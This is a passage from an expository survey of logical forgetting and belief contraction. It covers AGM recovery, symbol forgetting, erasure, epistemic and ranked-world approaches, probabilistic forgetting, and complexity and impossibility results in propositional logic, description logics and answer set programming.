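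A second counterexample shows that learning something entirely different can have the same effect. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. She then learns that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, and by recovery she still holds the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", so she must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

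Makinson replied that such examples rely on more than the belief set. We judge that the beliefs about the son and daughter should not return because we know that both came from the novel, but a bare belief set does not record which beliefs support which. Hansson instead argued for belief bases, which separate the beliefs that someone holds independently from those that merely follow from them, and in which recovery does not have to hold.

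Hansson also looked for a weaker condition that would prevent needless losses without implying recovery. His proposal, *core-retainment*, allows the system to discard a belief only if that belief helps derive a. More exactly, K must include some smaller belief set that does not imply a but would imply it if the discarded belief were added. For belief sets, core-retainment implies recovery, even though it seems much weaker.

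The conditional "if r, then q" never helps to derive r, because any beliefs that imply r with its help already imply r without it. A principle that protects every belief with no part in deriving r must therefore protect this conditional, which brings q back once r is believed again. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* treats this result as a reason to trust recovery again. It argues that recovery expresses the principle of minimal change and that a satisfactory alternative is hard to find.

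The best-known alternative for belief sets is *severe withdrawal*, which Rott proposed in 1991. When the system gives up r, it keeps only the beliefs that are more entrenched than r. If q is no more entrenched than r, the system may lose "if r, then q" along with q, and recovery can fail.

Severe withdrawal has its own problem, however. Given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one means losing the other. A scholar who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal doesn't allow both options. Garapa and colleagues report a suggestion by Lindström and Rabinowicz that AGM contraction keeps too much and severe withdrawal too little, so a reasonable contraction should lie between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, revised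 in July 2026, finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy recovery is still an open problem.

For belief bases, a different condition, called *relevance*, prevents needless losses. It permits the removal of a sentence only if some set that contains the contracted base and is contained in the original one implies *a* with that sentence but not without it. Booth and Meyer note that for belief sets in classical logic, relevance is equivalent to recovery if closure, inclusion and vacuity also hold. The same demand for minimal loss therefore leads to recovery when every consequence counts as a belief, but not when only the stored sentences do. Checking relevance for a base also requires access to the stored sentences, whereas the six AGM postulates concern only what follows from the beliefs before and after.

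### Giving up a belief and giving up a word

Eiter and Kern-Isberner warn against confusing contraction with symbol forgetting, which removes a word from the vocabulary, and they also describe the difference in terms of worlds. Contraction by r adds worlds in which r is false, if there are none already. Symbol forgetting only removes from the existing worlds the information about whether r is true. If r is then put back into the vocabulary, each world splits into one where r is true and one where it is false, so symbol forgetting can produce the same result as a contraction.

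Delgrande argues that contraction nevertheless differs from symbol forgetting, which concerns only the language. Contraction concerns beliefs about some part of the world, so it depends on what sentences mean. For example, someone who learns that a friend does not own a bicycle may also stop believing that the friend owns a tyre repair kit.

Delgrande supports this view by asking how his own definition could be made to remove a single fact. The result must not imply the fact, but it should keep as many of the other beliefs as possible. Several largest belief sets may meet these conditions, so a preference is needed to select one, or to select several and keep only the beliefs they share. This is partial meet contraction again, which is why he counts Lin and Reiter's operation on single facts as contraction.

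Since that operation removes a fact and its negation together, Delgrande proposes expressing it as two contractions, one for each. If the system believes one of the two, contracting by the other has no effect. But the proposal does not cover a system that believes neither. If all it believes is "Mira or Ada is Lena's grandmother", then by vacuity neither contraction changes anything, yet forgetting r still removes that belief.

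The same example limits a result of Nayak, Chen and Lin. Delgrande reports that they showed that forgetting an atomic sentence in propositional logic satisfies the AGM postulates. If the system believes r, forgetting r is a contraction, because r is false in every world that forgetting adds, but if the system believes neither r nor its negation, vacuity can fail.

In *Forgetting in Action*, Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014) studied how an agent could forget a fact it had observed. In their example, a robot has to get through a door with a keypad. It knows that exactly one of two combinations, C1 or C2, opens the door, and it downloads the information that C1 is correct. Once inside, it performs a special action that cancels what it learned from the download. It still remembers downloading a combination and knows that one of the two works, but it no longer knows which.

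Rajaratnam and colleagues proved that this kind of forgetting satisfies versions of all six postulates, provided nothing the robot did in the meantime affects the fact or the robot's knowledge of it. They had to reword two, vacuity and recovery, because the robot forgets whether C1 works and not just that it does. Vacuity now applies only if the robot knows neither the fact nor its negation, and recovery allows adding back either one.

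Rajaratnam and colleagues also argue that the robot's forgetting differs from Lin and Reiter's. Before it forgets, the robot knows three things: C1 works, at least one of C1 and C2 works, and they do not both work. They say that forgetting the atomic sentence "C1 works" would replace all three with "true", leaving nothing. But Boole's formula, applied to all three together, leaves "C2 does not work". Their conclusion still stands, since the robot would no longer know that at least one combination works.

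Both operations are contractions by "C1 works", but they add different worlds. The robot initially allows only the world in which C1 works and C2 does not. Its own way of forgetting adds the world in which only C2 works, whereas removing the symbol adds the world in which neither works. The robot's background knowledge that exactly one combination is right favours the world in which only C2 works, but Boole's formula does not depend on such preferences.

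### Beliefs that have stopped being true

Contraction assumes that the world has stayed the same and only the beliefs have to change. Katsuno and Mendelzon introduced *erasure* for cases where the world may have changed so that a belief no longer holds. *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*, by Creignou, Ktari and Papini, illustrates the difference with an agent who believes that exactly one of two objects, A and B, is on a table, but does not know which.

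Contracting by "B is on the table" changes nothing, because the agent did not believe it. Suppose someone then sends a robot to make sure B is not on the table. The robot does nothing if the object there is A, but if it is B, the robot removes it and leaves the table empty. The agent must therefore allow for an empty table as well as the two original possibilities. Forgetting the symbol for "B is on the table" would also allow both objects to be there, leaving the agent with no information about either.

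For each allowed world in which the sentence is true, erasure adds the most similar worlds in which it is false. Contraction adds the worlds in which the sentence is false that are closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole, and does so only if the agent believes the sentence. Erasure therefore satisfies a weaker form of vacuity, which guarantees no change only when the agent already believes that the sentence is false. It still satisfies a form of recovery, since adding the sentence back excludes every world that erasure added.

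For an atomic sentence, the most similar world is usually the one that differs only in that sentence. Erasure then gives the same result as the literal forgetting of Lang and colleagues. Delgrande notes that he and two co-authors started from this result to define erasure for compound sentences.

When the system erases r in the family example, this measure of similarity admits the world in which p and q are true and r is false, so the system is left with p ∧ q. This makes little sense as a description of a change in the world, because Mira could not stop being Lena's grandmother while she remained the mother of Lena's father. The system would have to treat the rule as a fixed constraint on what can happen to exclude that world, and then erasing r would also cast doubt on p or q.

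## Forgetting as not knowing whether the fact holds

Contraction by r only makes a system stop believing r. If the system believes that Mira is not Lena's grandmother, contraction does not change that belief. Other definitions require ignorance, meaning that after forgetting, the system believes neither r nor its negation.

### Stating ignorance

Ordinary logic has no sentence for this state, because "not r, and not not-r" is a contradiction. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, adds an operator K for the purpose. Kr means that the agent knows r, which is the case if r is true in every world that the agent considers possible. The agent does not know whether r if

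¬Kr ∧ ¬K¬r

If an agent does not know whether r is true, it must consider possible at least one world where r is true and at least one where r is false. In the standard logic of knowledge, S5, the agent always considers the actual world possible, so whatever it knows is true.

*Knowledge updates* (Baral and Zhang, 2004) defines forgetting as the smallest change to an agent's state that makes this formula true. Forgetting is the reverse of sensing, after which the agent knows either r or its negation. Both change only the agent's information, so Mira is still Lena's grandmother afterwards. Erasure, by contrast, allows for the possibility that the world itself has changed.

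To make an agent forget an atomic sentence r, the procedure adds one world in which r is false if the agent knows r, or one in which r is true if it knows "not r". If the agent knows neither, the procedure changes nothing. An agent that knows p, q and r considers only one world possible, and the procedure may add any of the four worlds in which r is false. The four results match the four ways of admitting a single world in contraction, and in only one of them does the agent still know both p and q. The definition doesn't specify which world to add, so we can be certain only that the agent still knows "if r, then p and q".

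Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Knowledge Forgetting*, object to this loss. In their example, with the letters changed, an agent knows q and knows whether r. After Baral and Zhang's operation, it may no longer know q, although q has nothing to do with r. Zhang and Zhou require the new state to match a possible old one in everything except r, which leaves exactly Kq. But Kq is also true of an agent that knows both q and r, so removing r from the description of the agent doesn't guarantee that the agent doesn't know whether r holds.

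They also show that Boole's formula, which gave the wrong result for the sentence about the registrar, turns "the agent does not know whether r" into a contradiction.

### Whether the agent may know that it has forgotten

*Introspective forgetting* (van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, 2009) models forgetting as an event after which agents are ignorant and aware of their ignorance. After forgetting r, the agent considers versions of its old worlds in which r is true and versions in which r is false. Beliefs that do not involve r survive. In the running example, the agent then considers two worlds possible, both with p and q true, so it loses r and the rule but keeps p ∧ q.

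Such an agent can truthfully report that it doesn't know whether Mira is Lena's grandmother. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues contrast this with becoming unaware, in which the agent loses the symbol itself. Eiter and Kern-Isberner point out that an unaware agent cannot remember the answer later either.

Knowing that one has forgotten a fact differs from knowing that one is ignorant of it, because it involves a belief about the past. Some forms of that belief reveal the forgotten fact. If the agent remembers that it once knew *that* Mira is Lena's grandmother, it can infer r immediately, because only truths can be known. It learns nothing about the answer if it remembers only that it once knew *whether* she is. The robot that forgot a door combination had this second kind of memory, since it remembered downloading a combination but not which one.

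Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also consider properties with more than two values, such as a four-digit PIN. Describing the PIN takes forty atomic sentences, one for each digit in each position. An agent that forgot only whether the first digit is 7 would still know that it is none of the other nine, and could infer the 7 if it assumed that the code has a first digit. The agent therefore has to forget all ten sentences about that position together. The same applies to "Who is Lena's paternal grandmother?" if the agent has ruled out every candidate except Mira.

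### Forgetting compound sentences

*Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández-Duque, Nepomuceno-Fernández and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach to sentences such as "p and q". The first step is to list the shortest "or" statements that follow from the sentence, called its clauses. The clauses of "p and q" are p and q, while its negation has one clause, "not p or not q". Making any one clause false makes the sentence false.

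Forgetting *that* a sentence holds copies every world the agent considers possible, then makes every part of one chosen clause of the sentence false in the copies and leaves everything else unchanged. The agent then considers both the originals and the copies possible. Forgetting *whether* the sentence holds also adds a second set of copies, made in the same way but with a clause of the sentence's negation, so that the sentence is true in those copies.

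Suppose the agent knows p (Mira is Otto's mother) and q (Otto is Lena's father), and forgets whether both hold. If the chosen clause is p, the copies contain a world in which p is false but q is still true, so the agent still knows q. If the chosen clause is q, the agent still knows p. Fernández–Duque and colleagues count something as an effect of forgetting only if it holds whichever clauses are picked. In this example, the agent always still knows p or still knows q, but which one depends on the clause chosen.

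They describe two variants in which the agent loses more knowledge. The *strong* variant makes copies for all the clauses at once, so the agent knows neither p nor q. It still knows that at least one of them is true, because no copy makes both false. The operation that Fang and colleagues proposed for compound sentences removes that knowledge too.

In the *dependent* variant, the clause may differ from world to world. Suppose the agent does not know whether Otto is a dentist. In the world where he is, the copy might make p false, and in the world where he isn't, it might make q false. The agent then knows neither p nor q. But if it later learns that Mira is not Otto's mother, it concludes that Otto is a dentist. The same kind of accident occurs in maxichoice contraction.

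Fernández–Duque and colleagues prove that forgetting whether a sentence holds differs from forgetting the sentence and then its negation. Suppose an agent knows that p and q are both false, and the sentence is "p and q are not both true". Forgetting whether it holds adds a world in which both are true, so the agent still knows that p and q have the same truth value. If the agent instead forgets the sentence and then its negation, the second step also copies this new world and may make only q false in the copy. The agent then considers it possible that p is true and q is false.

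Forgetting that a sentence holds also satisfies only some of the postulates for contraction. The basic version violates vacuity. An agent that knows p is true and q is false has no belief in "p and q" to give up, but the operation may pick the clause p and remove the agent's knowledge that Mira is Otto's mother. A variant that acts only when the agent knows the sentence avoids this. Recovery holds if the agent knew the sentence to begin with, for the same reason as in contraction.

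An agent that forgets *whether* a fact holds may not recover all its earlier knowledge when the fact is announced. Suppose the agent knows that Mira is Lena's grandmother and Ada is not, and it forgets whether "Mira or Ada is Lena's grandmother" is true. One of the copies may make both women her grandmothers. Announcing that at least one of them is her grandmother does not remove that copy, so the agent does not regain the knowledge that Ada is not.

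### Ranking worlds by plausibility

Fernández-Duque and colleagues don't rank worlds because they see no natural order among the worlds that an agent *knows* not to be actual. With beliefs, however, an agent can find some of the possibilities it rejects more far-fetched than others, and Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1988 to represent this.

A ranking function gives each world a rank, which is a whole number from 0 upwards, with lower ranks for more plausible worlds. At least one world must have rank 0. The agent believes whatever is true in every world with rank 0. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, so the rank of "not r" measures how firmly the agent believes r.

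Suppose the world in which p, q and r are all true has rank 0, the world in which only r is false has rank 1, and the other six have rank 2. The agent believes all three, but believes p and q more firmly than r, because "not p" and "not q" have rank 2 and "not r" has rank 1. Subtracting 1 from the rank of every world in which r is false makes the agent ignorant of r.

| Worlds | Before | Not-r worlds lowered by 1 | r removed, then restored |
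|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and r true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p and q true, r false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r true, p or q false (three worlds) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| r false, p or q false (three worlds) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

After the lowering, r and "not r" both have rank 0, so the agent finds them equally plausible. It still believes p ∧ q, which is true in both worlds at rank 0, but it has given up the rule. This happens because the initial ranks made an exception to the rule more plausible than an error about p or q. If the exception had rank 2 instead, and the two worlds where r is false and exactly one of p and q is true had rank 1, the agent would keep the rule after the same operation but be unsure whether p and q are both true.

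If the agent had no opinion about r to begin with, both r and "not r" would already have rank 0, so there would be no need to lower any rank. A belief such as "Mira or Ada is Lena's grandmother" would therefore survive, although symbol forgetting destroys it.

### Symbol forgetting on ranked worlds

The last column of the table shows the ranks after *marginalisation*, which removes r from the vocabulary. Each combination of values for p and q takes the lower of the ranks it had with r true and with r false, so "p and q" gets rank 0 and the other three combinations get rank 2. *Lifting* then brings r back by giving each combination the same rank whether r is true or false.

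Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021) prove in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* that marginalisation leaves an agent with exactly the beliefs that Delgrande's definition of symbol forgetting yields. Marginalisation extends his definition because it also determines how firmly the agent holds the remaining beliefs.

Lowering the ranks and marginalising leave the example agent with the same beliefs, so a test of its current beliefs alone would not distinguish them, but the agent responds differently to new information. If it now learns that Mira is not Otto's mother, then after marginalisation and lifting it has no view about r, because all the worlds in which p is false have rank 2. After the lowering, the worlds in which both p and r are false have rank 1, so it concludes that Mira is not Lena's grandmother. It would not have drawn this conclusion before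 forgetting, when all the worlds in which p is false had rank 2.

Marginalisation is one of several psychologically different kinds of forgetting that Beierle, Kern-Isberner and colleagues represented with ranking functions in a 2019 framework. Becker and colleagues say it corresponds to focusing, in which a person keeps their beliefs about what matters for a task and sets the rest aside, perhaps only temporarily. Marginalisation removes symbols, while the other kinds in the framework concern sentences. Delgrande would not call contraction forgetting, but Becker and colleagues consider his usage too narrow.

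They also tried to carry the properties of Delgrande's operation over to sentences, and found that the only operation satisfying them all gives up every belief except logical truths. Two of the translated properties are mostly responsible for this result.

- Forgetting a sentence and then a stronger one has the same effect as forgetting only the stronger one.
- Forgetting "a or b" has the same effect as forgetting a and then b.

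Let s be a sentence unrelated to r, such as "Lena lives in Lisbon". Since "r and s" is stronger than r, forgetting r and then "r and s" is the same as forgetting "r and s" alone. By the second property, it is also the same as forgetting "r, or both r and s", which is equivalent to r. Forgetting "r and s" is therefore the same as forgetting r, and by the same argument the same as forgetting s. So forgetting the fact about Lena's grandmother also means forgetting where Lena lives, and everything else.

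Becker and colleagues take this as support for the view that removing symbols and giving up beliefs are essentially different. However, their proof depends on how they translate Delgrande's properties. Those properties concern removing two sets of symbols together, which Becker and colleagues translate as forgetting "a or b", because an agent that gives up "a and b" may lose only one of the two. They leave open which properties could be changed to avoid the result.

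### Which probability to aim for

Probabilities make the choice of a target explicit. The counterpart of marginalisation is to sum r out, by adding the probabilities of the worlds that differ only in r:

P(p, q) = P(p, q, r) + P(p, q, ¬r)

The result assigns no probability to r. *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (Straccia and Casini, 2024) also defines a way to return to a larger vocabulary, which divides each world's probability equally among the ways of extending it. When r is added back, it gets half the probability of every combination of p and q, or 50 per cent overall, whatever the system believes about Mira, Otto and Lena.

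An even split has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that researchers also apply to language models' answers, but it is not the same as having no evidence. The claims p and q are evidence about r. Suppose that before reading any document that states r, the system is 90 per cent sure that p and q are both true, is certain of the rule, and gives r a 5 per cent chance if p or q is false. The probability of r is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5 per cent. Next it reads documents that state r, which are twenty times as likely to exist if r is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, reading them multiplies the odds of r by twenty and also makes p and q more likely.

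| State of the system | p and q both true | r true |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading documents that state r | 90% | 90.5% |
| After reading them | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| r summed out, then restored by an even split | 98.9% | 50% |
| Effect of those documents withdrawn | 90% | 90.5% |

The even split gives a probability of 49.5 per cent to the combination in which p and q are true and r is false. The system had given this combination a probability of zero, so it now has a strong doubt about the rule for this one family, with no evidence to support it. If the rule stayed certain, r would have to be at least as probable as "p and q", so lowering r to 50 per cent would force "p and q" down to 50 per cent or less.

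Removing the documents' effect divides the odds by twenty, which returns them to what they would have been without the documents. The system is still 90.5 per cent sure that Mira is Lena's grandmother, so it is far from ignorant. Whenever the remaining beliefs support the target fact, defining forgetting as ignorance requires a different result from defining it as the removal of particular evidence.

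If the system also loses p and q, 50 per cent is instead too high. Suppose it retains only the information that Lena's two grandmothers are among the 10,000 women in a town. Each woman then has a 0.02 per cent chance of being one of them. Giving each woman a 50 per cent chance would make the expected number of grandmothers 5,000 instead of two.

The right target depends on how the system reached its present probabilities. Another system might have reached the same 98.9 and 99.5 per cent through better evidence for p and q, without reading any document that states r. That system would have nothing to withdraw, so its probability for r should stay at 99.5 per cent. Telling the two systems apart requires a record of what each piece of evidence contributed.

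## What logical forgetting costs and where it cannot be done

The definitions so far specify what should remain after forgetting, but not how long the result takes to compute, how much space it takes to store, or how hard it is to check a result that someone else supplies. For the same knowledge base, one of these tasks may be easy and another practically impossible.

Papers on forgetting often recommend it as a way to simplify what a system knows. Liberatore (2020) quotes eight of them in *The ghosts of forgotten things* and points out that removing symbols can also make a knowledge base longer.

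### How removing symbols adds length

Liberatore measures the size of a formula by counting the occurrences of atomic sentences in it. The running example, p ∧ q ∧ (p ∧ q → r), has size five. To forget r, Boole's operation copies the formula and replaces r in both copies. Each copy then has size four, for a total of eight, though in this case they simplify to p ∧ q, which has size two. If nothing simplifies, each further atomic sentence to be forgotten doubles the number of copies. Forgetting ten atomic sentences takes 1,024 copies, one for each combination of their truth values, and forgetting twenty takes about a million.

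Delgrande's procedure of merging "or" statements avoids copying the whole formula, but the result still grows if the forgotten symbol connects many statements. In Liberatore's example, a laptop doesn't start if its battery is low, its backup power unit is faulty and there is a blackout. This leaves a report unfinished, a film unwatched and a game unplayed. One rule leads from the three conditions to the laptop's failure, and three more lead from the failure to its effects, for a total size of ten. Forgetting the failure removes this middle step, so each effect needs its own rule that repeats all three conditions, and the size rises to twelve. With ten conditions and ten effects, it would rise from 31 to 110.

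*On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments* (Wang, 2015) gives an example in which forgetting makes the number of rules grow exponentially. Suppose an office issues a certificate to anyone who meets n requirements, and each requirement has its own two documents, either of which is enough to meet it. This takes 2n + 1 rules. If the system forgets the requirements, it needs rules that lead directly from documents to the certificate, one for every way of choosing a document for each requirement. For twenty requirements, 41 rules become 1,048,576, and no shorter list of rules is equivalent.

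This length comes from the format. We could write in a single sentence that the office issues the certificate to anyone who, for each requirement, has either the first or the second document. With twenty requirements, that sentence has size 41. But it isn't a rule of the original kind, because its condition contains "or" as well as "and".

The number of forgotten symbols matters more than the size of the knowledge base. Forgetting one atomic sentence at most squares the number of "or" statements, so forgetting r alone takes little computation. But each further atomic sentence can square the number again, and a relation covers many atomic sentences. For 1,000 people, forgetting the word "grandmother" means forgetting a million sentences of the form "x is z's grandmother".

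### Computing the result and writing it briefly

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, to prove that a knowledge base is free of contradiction, it is enough to give one world that it allows. Deciding whether a knowledge base is free of contradiction is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

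Lang and colleagues show that forgetting takes more than polynomial time in general if P ≠ NP. If a system forgets every atomic sentence in its knowledge base, the result must be equivalent to "true" if the knowledge base was consistent and to "false" if it was contradictory. Deciding whether a knowledge base is consistent is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method of forgetting would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

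In that argument the result is a single word, and only finding it is hard. Lang and colleagues also proved that the result does not always have a formula of polynomial size, however long one searches, unless NP ∩ coNP ⊆ P/poly. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof, and P/poly contains those that circuits of polynomial size can answer, with a separate circuit for each input length. Complexity theorists consider this inclusion unlikely, so the shortcut in the certificate example is probably not available in every case.

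Many particular knowledge bases do shrink, so Liberatore studied how hard it is to determine which ones. The problem is to decide whether some formula within a given size limit expresses the result of forgetting. He also considered knowledge bases that are already as short as possible, because redundancy in the original can hide growth. Suppose a formula has size 100 but could be rewritten with size 10. If the shortest result of forgetting has size 20, forgetting has doubled the minimum size, even though the new formula is a fifth the size of the original.

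Liberatore's problem lies above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. A Σ₂ᵖ question has the form "is there an x such that for every y ...?", and a Π₂ᵖ question has the form "for every x, is there a y ...?". A Σ₃ᵖ question starts with "is there" and alternates twice, as Liberatore's does: is there a short formula such that, for every combination of truth values of the remaining atomic sentences, the formula allows that combination exactly if there is a matching world in the original?

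Liberatore proved that, for knowledge bases written as lists of "or" statements, the problem is in Σ₃ᵖ and is D₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as answering a Σ₂ᵖ question and a Π₂ᵖ question together. A *Horn* knowledge base consists of facts and rules such as "if p and q, then r", possibly with prohibitions such as "not both p and q". For Horn knowledge bases, he proved that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ and is Dᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as answering an NP question and a coNP question together. The exact classes are still unknown, though Liberatore thinks Σ₂ᵖ is the likely answer for the Horn case. Researchers took about twenty years to classify the corresponding problem without forgetting.

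### Checking a result that someone else supplies

Suppose a system returns p ∧ q as the result of forgetting r. We can easily see that r no longer occurs in the formula, but a correct result must also add no information and lose none beyond what involved r. Wang classified the checks for added and lost information separately.

A single world that the old knowledge base allows and the new one excludes shows that the system has added something, so checking that it has added nothing is in coNP. Confirming that it has lost nothing else means showing that, for every world the new knowledge base allows, some truth values for the forgotten sentences satisfy the old one. Here p ∧ q allows only one combination of p and q, and making r true satisfies the old knowledge base. With fifty forgotten sentences, there could be about 10¹⁵ combinations to try for each remaining world. Confirming that nothing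 else was lost is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so in general it is harder than confirming that nothing was added.

| Form of the knowledge base | Size of the result in the same form | Checking that nothing was added | Checking that nothing was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" statements of any length | Can be exponential | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Horn | Can be exponential | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
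| "Or" statements with at most two parts | At most quadratic | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| List of cases | No larger than the original | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Statements with at most two parts are easy to handle because merging two of them produces another statement with at most two parts, and only a limited number of such statements exist. The grandmother rule, "not p or not q or r", has three parts, so it does not fit this form.

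A list of cases joins descriptions with "or", as in "p and q and r, or p and not q". To forget r, the system deletes it from every case. This works because forgetting a symbol in "A or B" is the same as forgetting it in A and in B separately. The same is not true of "A and B", as an example shows. Forgetting r in the sentence "r" leaves nothing, and so does forgetting it in "if r, then Mira is over thirty", but forgetting it in the two sentences joined by "and" leaves "Mira is over thirty".

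A related problem is deciding whether a knowledge base is already independent of r. Searching the text for r is fast but can give a false positive, since "q, and r or not r" contains r but is equivalent to q. Lang and colleagues proved that deciding independence exactly is coNP-complete in general. They also proved that deciding whether two knowledge bases would be equivalent after a set of symbols was removed from both is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

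### The form in which knowledge is stored

Since forgetting is easy in a list of cases, a system could convert its knowledge base into a suitable form in advance. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms. Of those that allow fast queries, only four let a system forget any number of symbols in polynomial time.

One of the four forms is a list of cases, and another is a complete list of the allowed worlds. A third lists all the strongest "or" statements that follow from the knowledge base. To forget a symbol from this form, the system deletes every statement that mentions it. This loses nothing else, because the list already contains every indirect consequence. The fourth form, called DNNF, nests "and" and "or" freely but never repeats an atomic sentence in different parts of the same "and", so the system can forget a symbol in each part separately.

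This advantage is lost in a *deterministic* DNNF, which also requires the alternatives in every "or" to exclude each other. A program can then count the allowed worlds quickly, which is useful for calculating probabilities. The formula "r and p, or not r and q" meets the requirement because r can't be both true and false. Deleting r leaves "p or q", which can both be true, so the system has to rewrite the formula, for example as "p, or not p and q".

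Rewriting is not always this easy. Darwiche and Marquis showed that no polynomial-time method can forget even one symbol in a deterministic DNNF unless P = NP. *On Compiling DNNFs without Determinism* (2017) proved this without the assumption. It describes a family of formulas that have compact deterministic DNNFs. After a single auxiliary symbol is forgotten, every deterministic DNNF for the result is exponentially large, although a compact ordinary DNNF still exists.

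Ordered binary decision diagrams, which test atomic sentences in a fixed order to determine whether a world is allowed, fall in between. They support fast forgetting of one symbol but not of many. So two systems with the same beliefs can need very different amounts of computation to forget the same symbol. Converting to DNNF doesn't remove the difficulty either, because some knowledge bases have no compact DNNF unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which theorists also consider unlikely.

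The wording of a knowledge base can by itself make forgetting take longer. In *Reconstructing a single-head formula to facilitate logical forgetting* (2020), Liberatore shows that forgetting takes polynomial time in Horn knowledge bases made up only of facts and rules if no two of them have the same conclusion. The system can then replace a forgotten symbol with the conditions of the only rule that yields it. The certificate example lacks this property because two documents prove each requirement. Sometimes a rule that duplicates a conclusion is redundant and can be dropped, as "if a, then c" can when the knowledge base also contains "if a, then b" and "if b, then c". Liberatore's algorithm finds an equivalent knowledge base without duplicate conclusions whenever there is one, but it may take exponential time.

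### Results that the language cannot state

In propositional logic, forgetting always has a finite result, though it can be enormous. In predicate logic, a finite result may not exist, which Delgrande notes that Lin and Reiter recognised when they defined forgetting for relations. Suppose, for example, that a knowledge base says marriage pairs each grandmother in a village with exactly one grandfather and each grandfather with exactly one grandmother. Forgetting "married to" in Lin and Reiter's sense leaves the claim that some such pairing exists, which means that there are equally many grandmothers and grandfathers.

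Ordinary predicate logic can't express this in a single sentence. It can express that if there are exactly three grandmothers, there are exactly three grandfathers, and it can do the same for any other particular number. Under Delgrande's definition, the result can be the whole infinite list of these sentences. The list is still slightly weaker than Lin and Reiter's claim, because it allows two infinite groups of different sizes.

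Description logics are less expressive than predicate logic, and most are designed so that a program can always decide whether one statement follows from others. People use them to write ontologies, which define the concepts of a field such as medicine. The basic description logic, ALC, can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not" and can say that some or all of the things related to an individual fall under a concept. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025) warn that uniform interpolants, which express the result of forgetting in a finite form, are not guaranteed to exist in the logics practitioners use.

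For example, suppose an ontology contains the rules that everyone in a register is a person and that every person has a mother who is a person. Forgetting "person" leaves the consequences that everyone in the register has a mother, that this mother has a mother, and so on without end. A finite ALC ontology that uses only "registered" and "mother" can't express exactly these consequences, because each of its sentences reaches back a limited number of generations, say ten at most. Suppose a registered woman's line of mothers stops after eleven generations and no one else in it is registered. Within ten generations of her, the line looks endless, and the original ontology doesn't require an unregistered woman, considered on her own, to have a mother. The new ontology would therefore permit this broken line, which the original ruled out.

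In *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics* (2011), Lutz and Wolter showed that deciding whether a uniform interpolant exists in ALC is complete for doubly exponential time, or roughly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for an ontology of size n. If one exists, the length of the shortest may be triply exponential in n, but no worse. The function 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) is 16 for n = 1, 65,536 for n = 2 and about 10⁷⁷ for n = 3. Liberatore cites a similar lower bound for EL, a simpler description logic without "or" and "not".

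### Rules that depend on missing information

Answer set programming, a rule language for problems such as planning and configuration, allows rules that rely on the absence of information, such as "a, unless b". From this rule alone, a follows, but it no longer does if someone adds the fact b. Monotony therefore fails, because adding information can remove conclusions. Boole's operation doesn't work here, since joining two programs with "or" doesn't produce a program. Delgrande also reports that several early methods of forgetting gave different results for equivalent programs.

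The natural requirement, *strong persistence*, is that the reduced program must have the same answer sets as the original, apart from the forgotten symbols, whatever rules someone later adds to both, provided those rules do not mention them. An answer set is a possible set of conclusions. Testing a candidate set means deleting every rule that it blocks through an "unless" and dropping the "unless" conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it satisfies the simplified rules and no smaller set does.

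In *You Can't Always Forget What You Want* (2016), Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite proved that no method of forgetting can always satisfy strong persistence. A version of the running example shows why. The program has four rules:

- Mira is Lena's grandmother, unless Ada is.
- Ada is Lena's grandmother, unless Mira is.
- If Mira is Lena's grandmother, Mira is invited.
- If Ada is Lena's grandmother, Ada is invited.

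The original program has two answer sets, one in which only Mira is invited and one in which only Ada is. Suppose forgetting who the grandmother is produces a program Q that mentions only the invitations and satisfies strong persistence. Three possible additions determine what Q must do when we assume that both women are invited and simplify its rules accordingly.

1. If we add "Mira is invited", the original has an answer set in which Ada is the grandmother and both women are invited. Q must also permit both invitations, so the smaller set with only Mira invited must violate its simplified rules.
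2. If we add "Ada is invited", the same reasoning shows that the set with only Ada invited must violate them.
3. If we add "if either is invited, so is the other", the original again has both women invited. The set with nobody invited satisfies the added rule, so it must violate Q's simplified rules.

Both invitations together therefore satisfy the simplified rules, and no smaller set does, so they form an answer set of Q even with nothing added. But the original program never invites both women by itself, so no such Q can exist.

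Gonçalves and his co-authors also give an exact criterion for when forgetting is possible. A set of conclusions in the remaining vocabulary can be completed with forgotten symbols so that the rules hold and none of those symbols is superfluous. Each completion gives a collection of the sets of remaining conclusions, including smaller ones, that satisfy the simplified rules. Forgetting is impossible exactly if some set of conclusions has such collections but none is contained in all the others. For the set with both women invited, the completion with Mira as grandmother gives "only Mira invited" and "both invited", while the one with Ada gives "only Ada invited" and "both invited". Neither collection contains the other, so the system can't forget who the grandmother is without violating strong persistence.

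### Contractions that no program can compute

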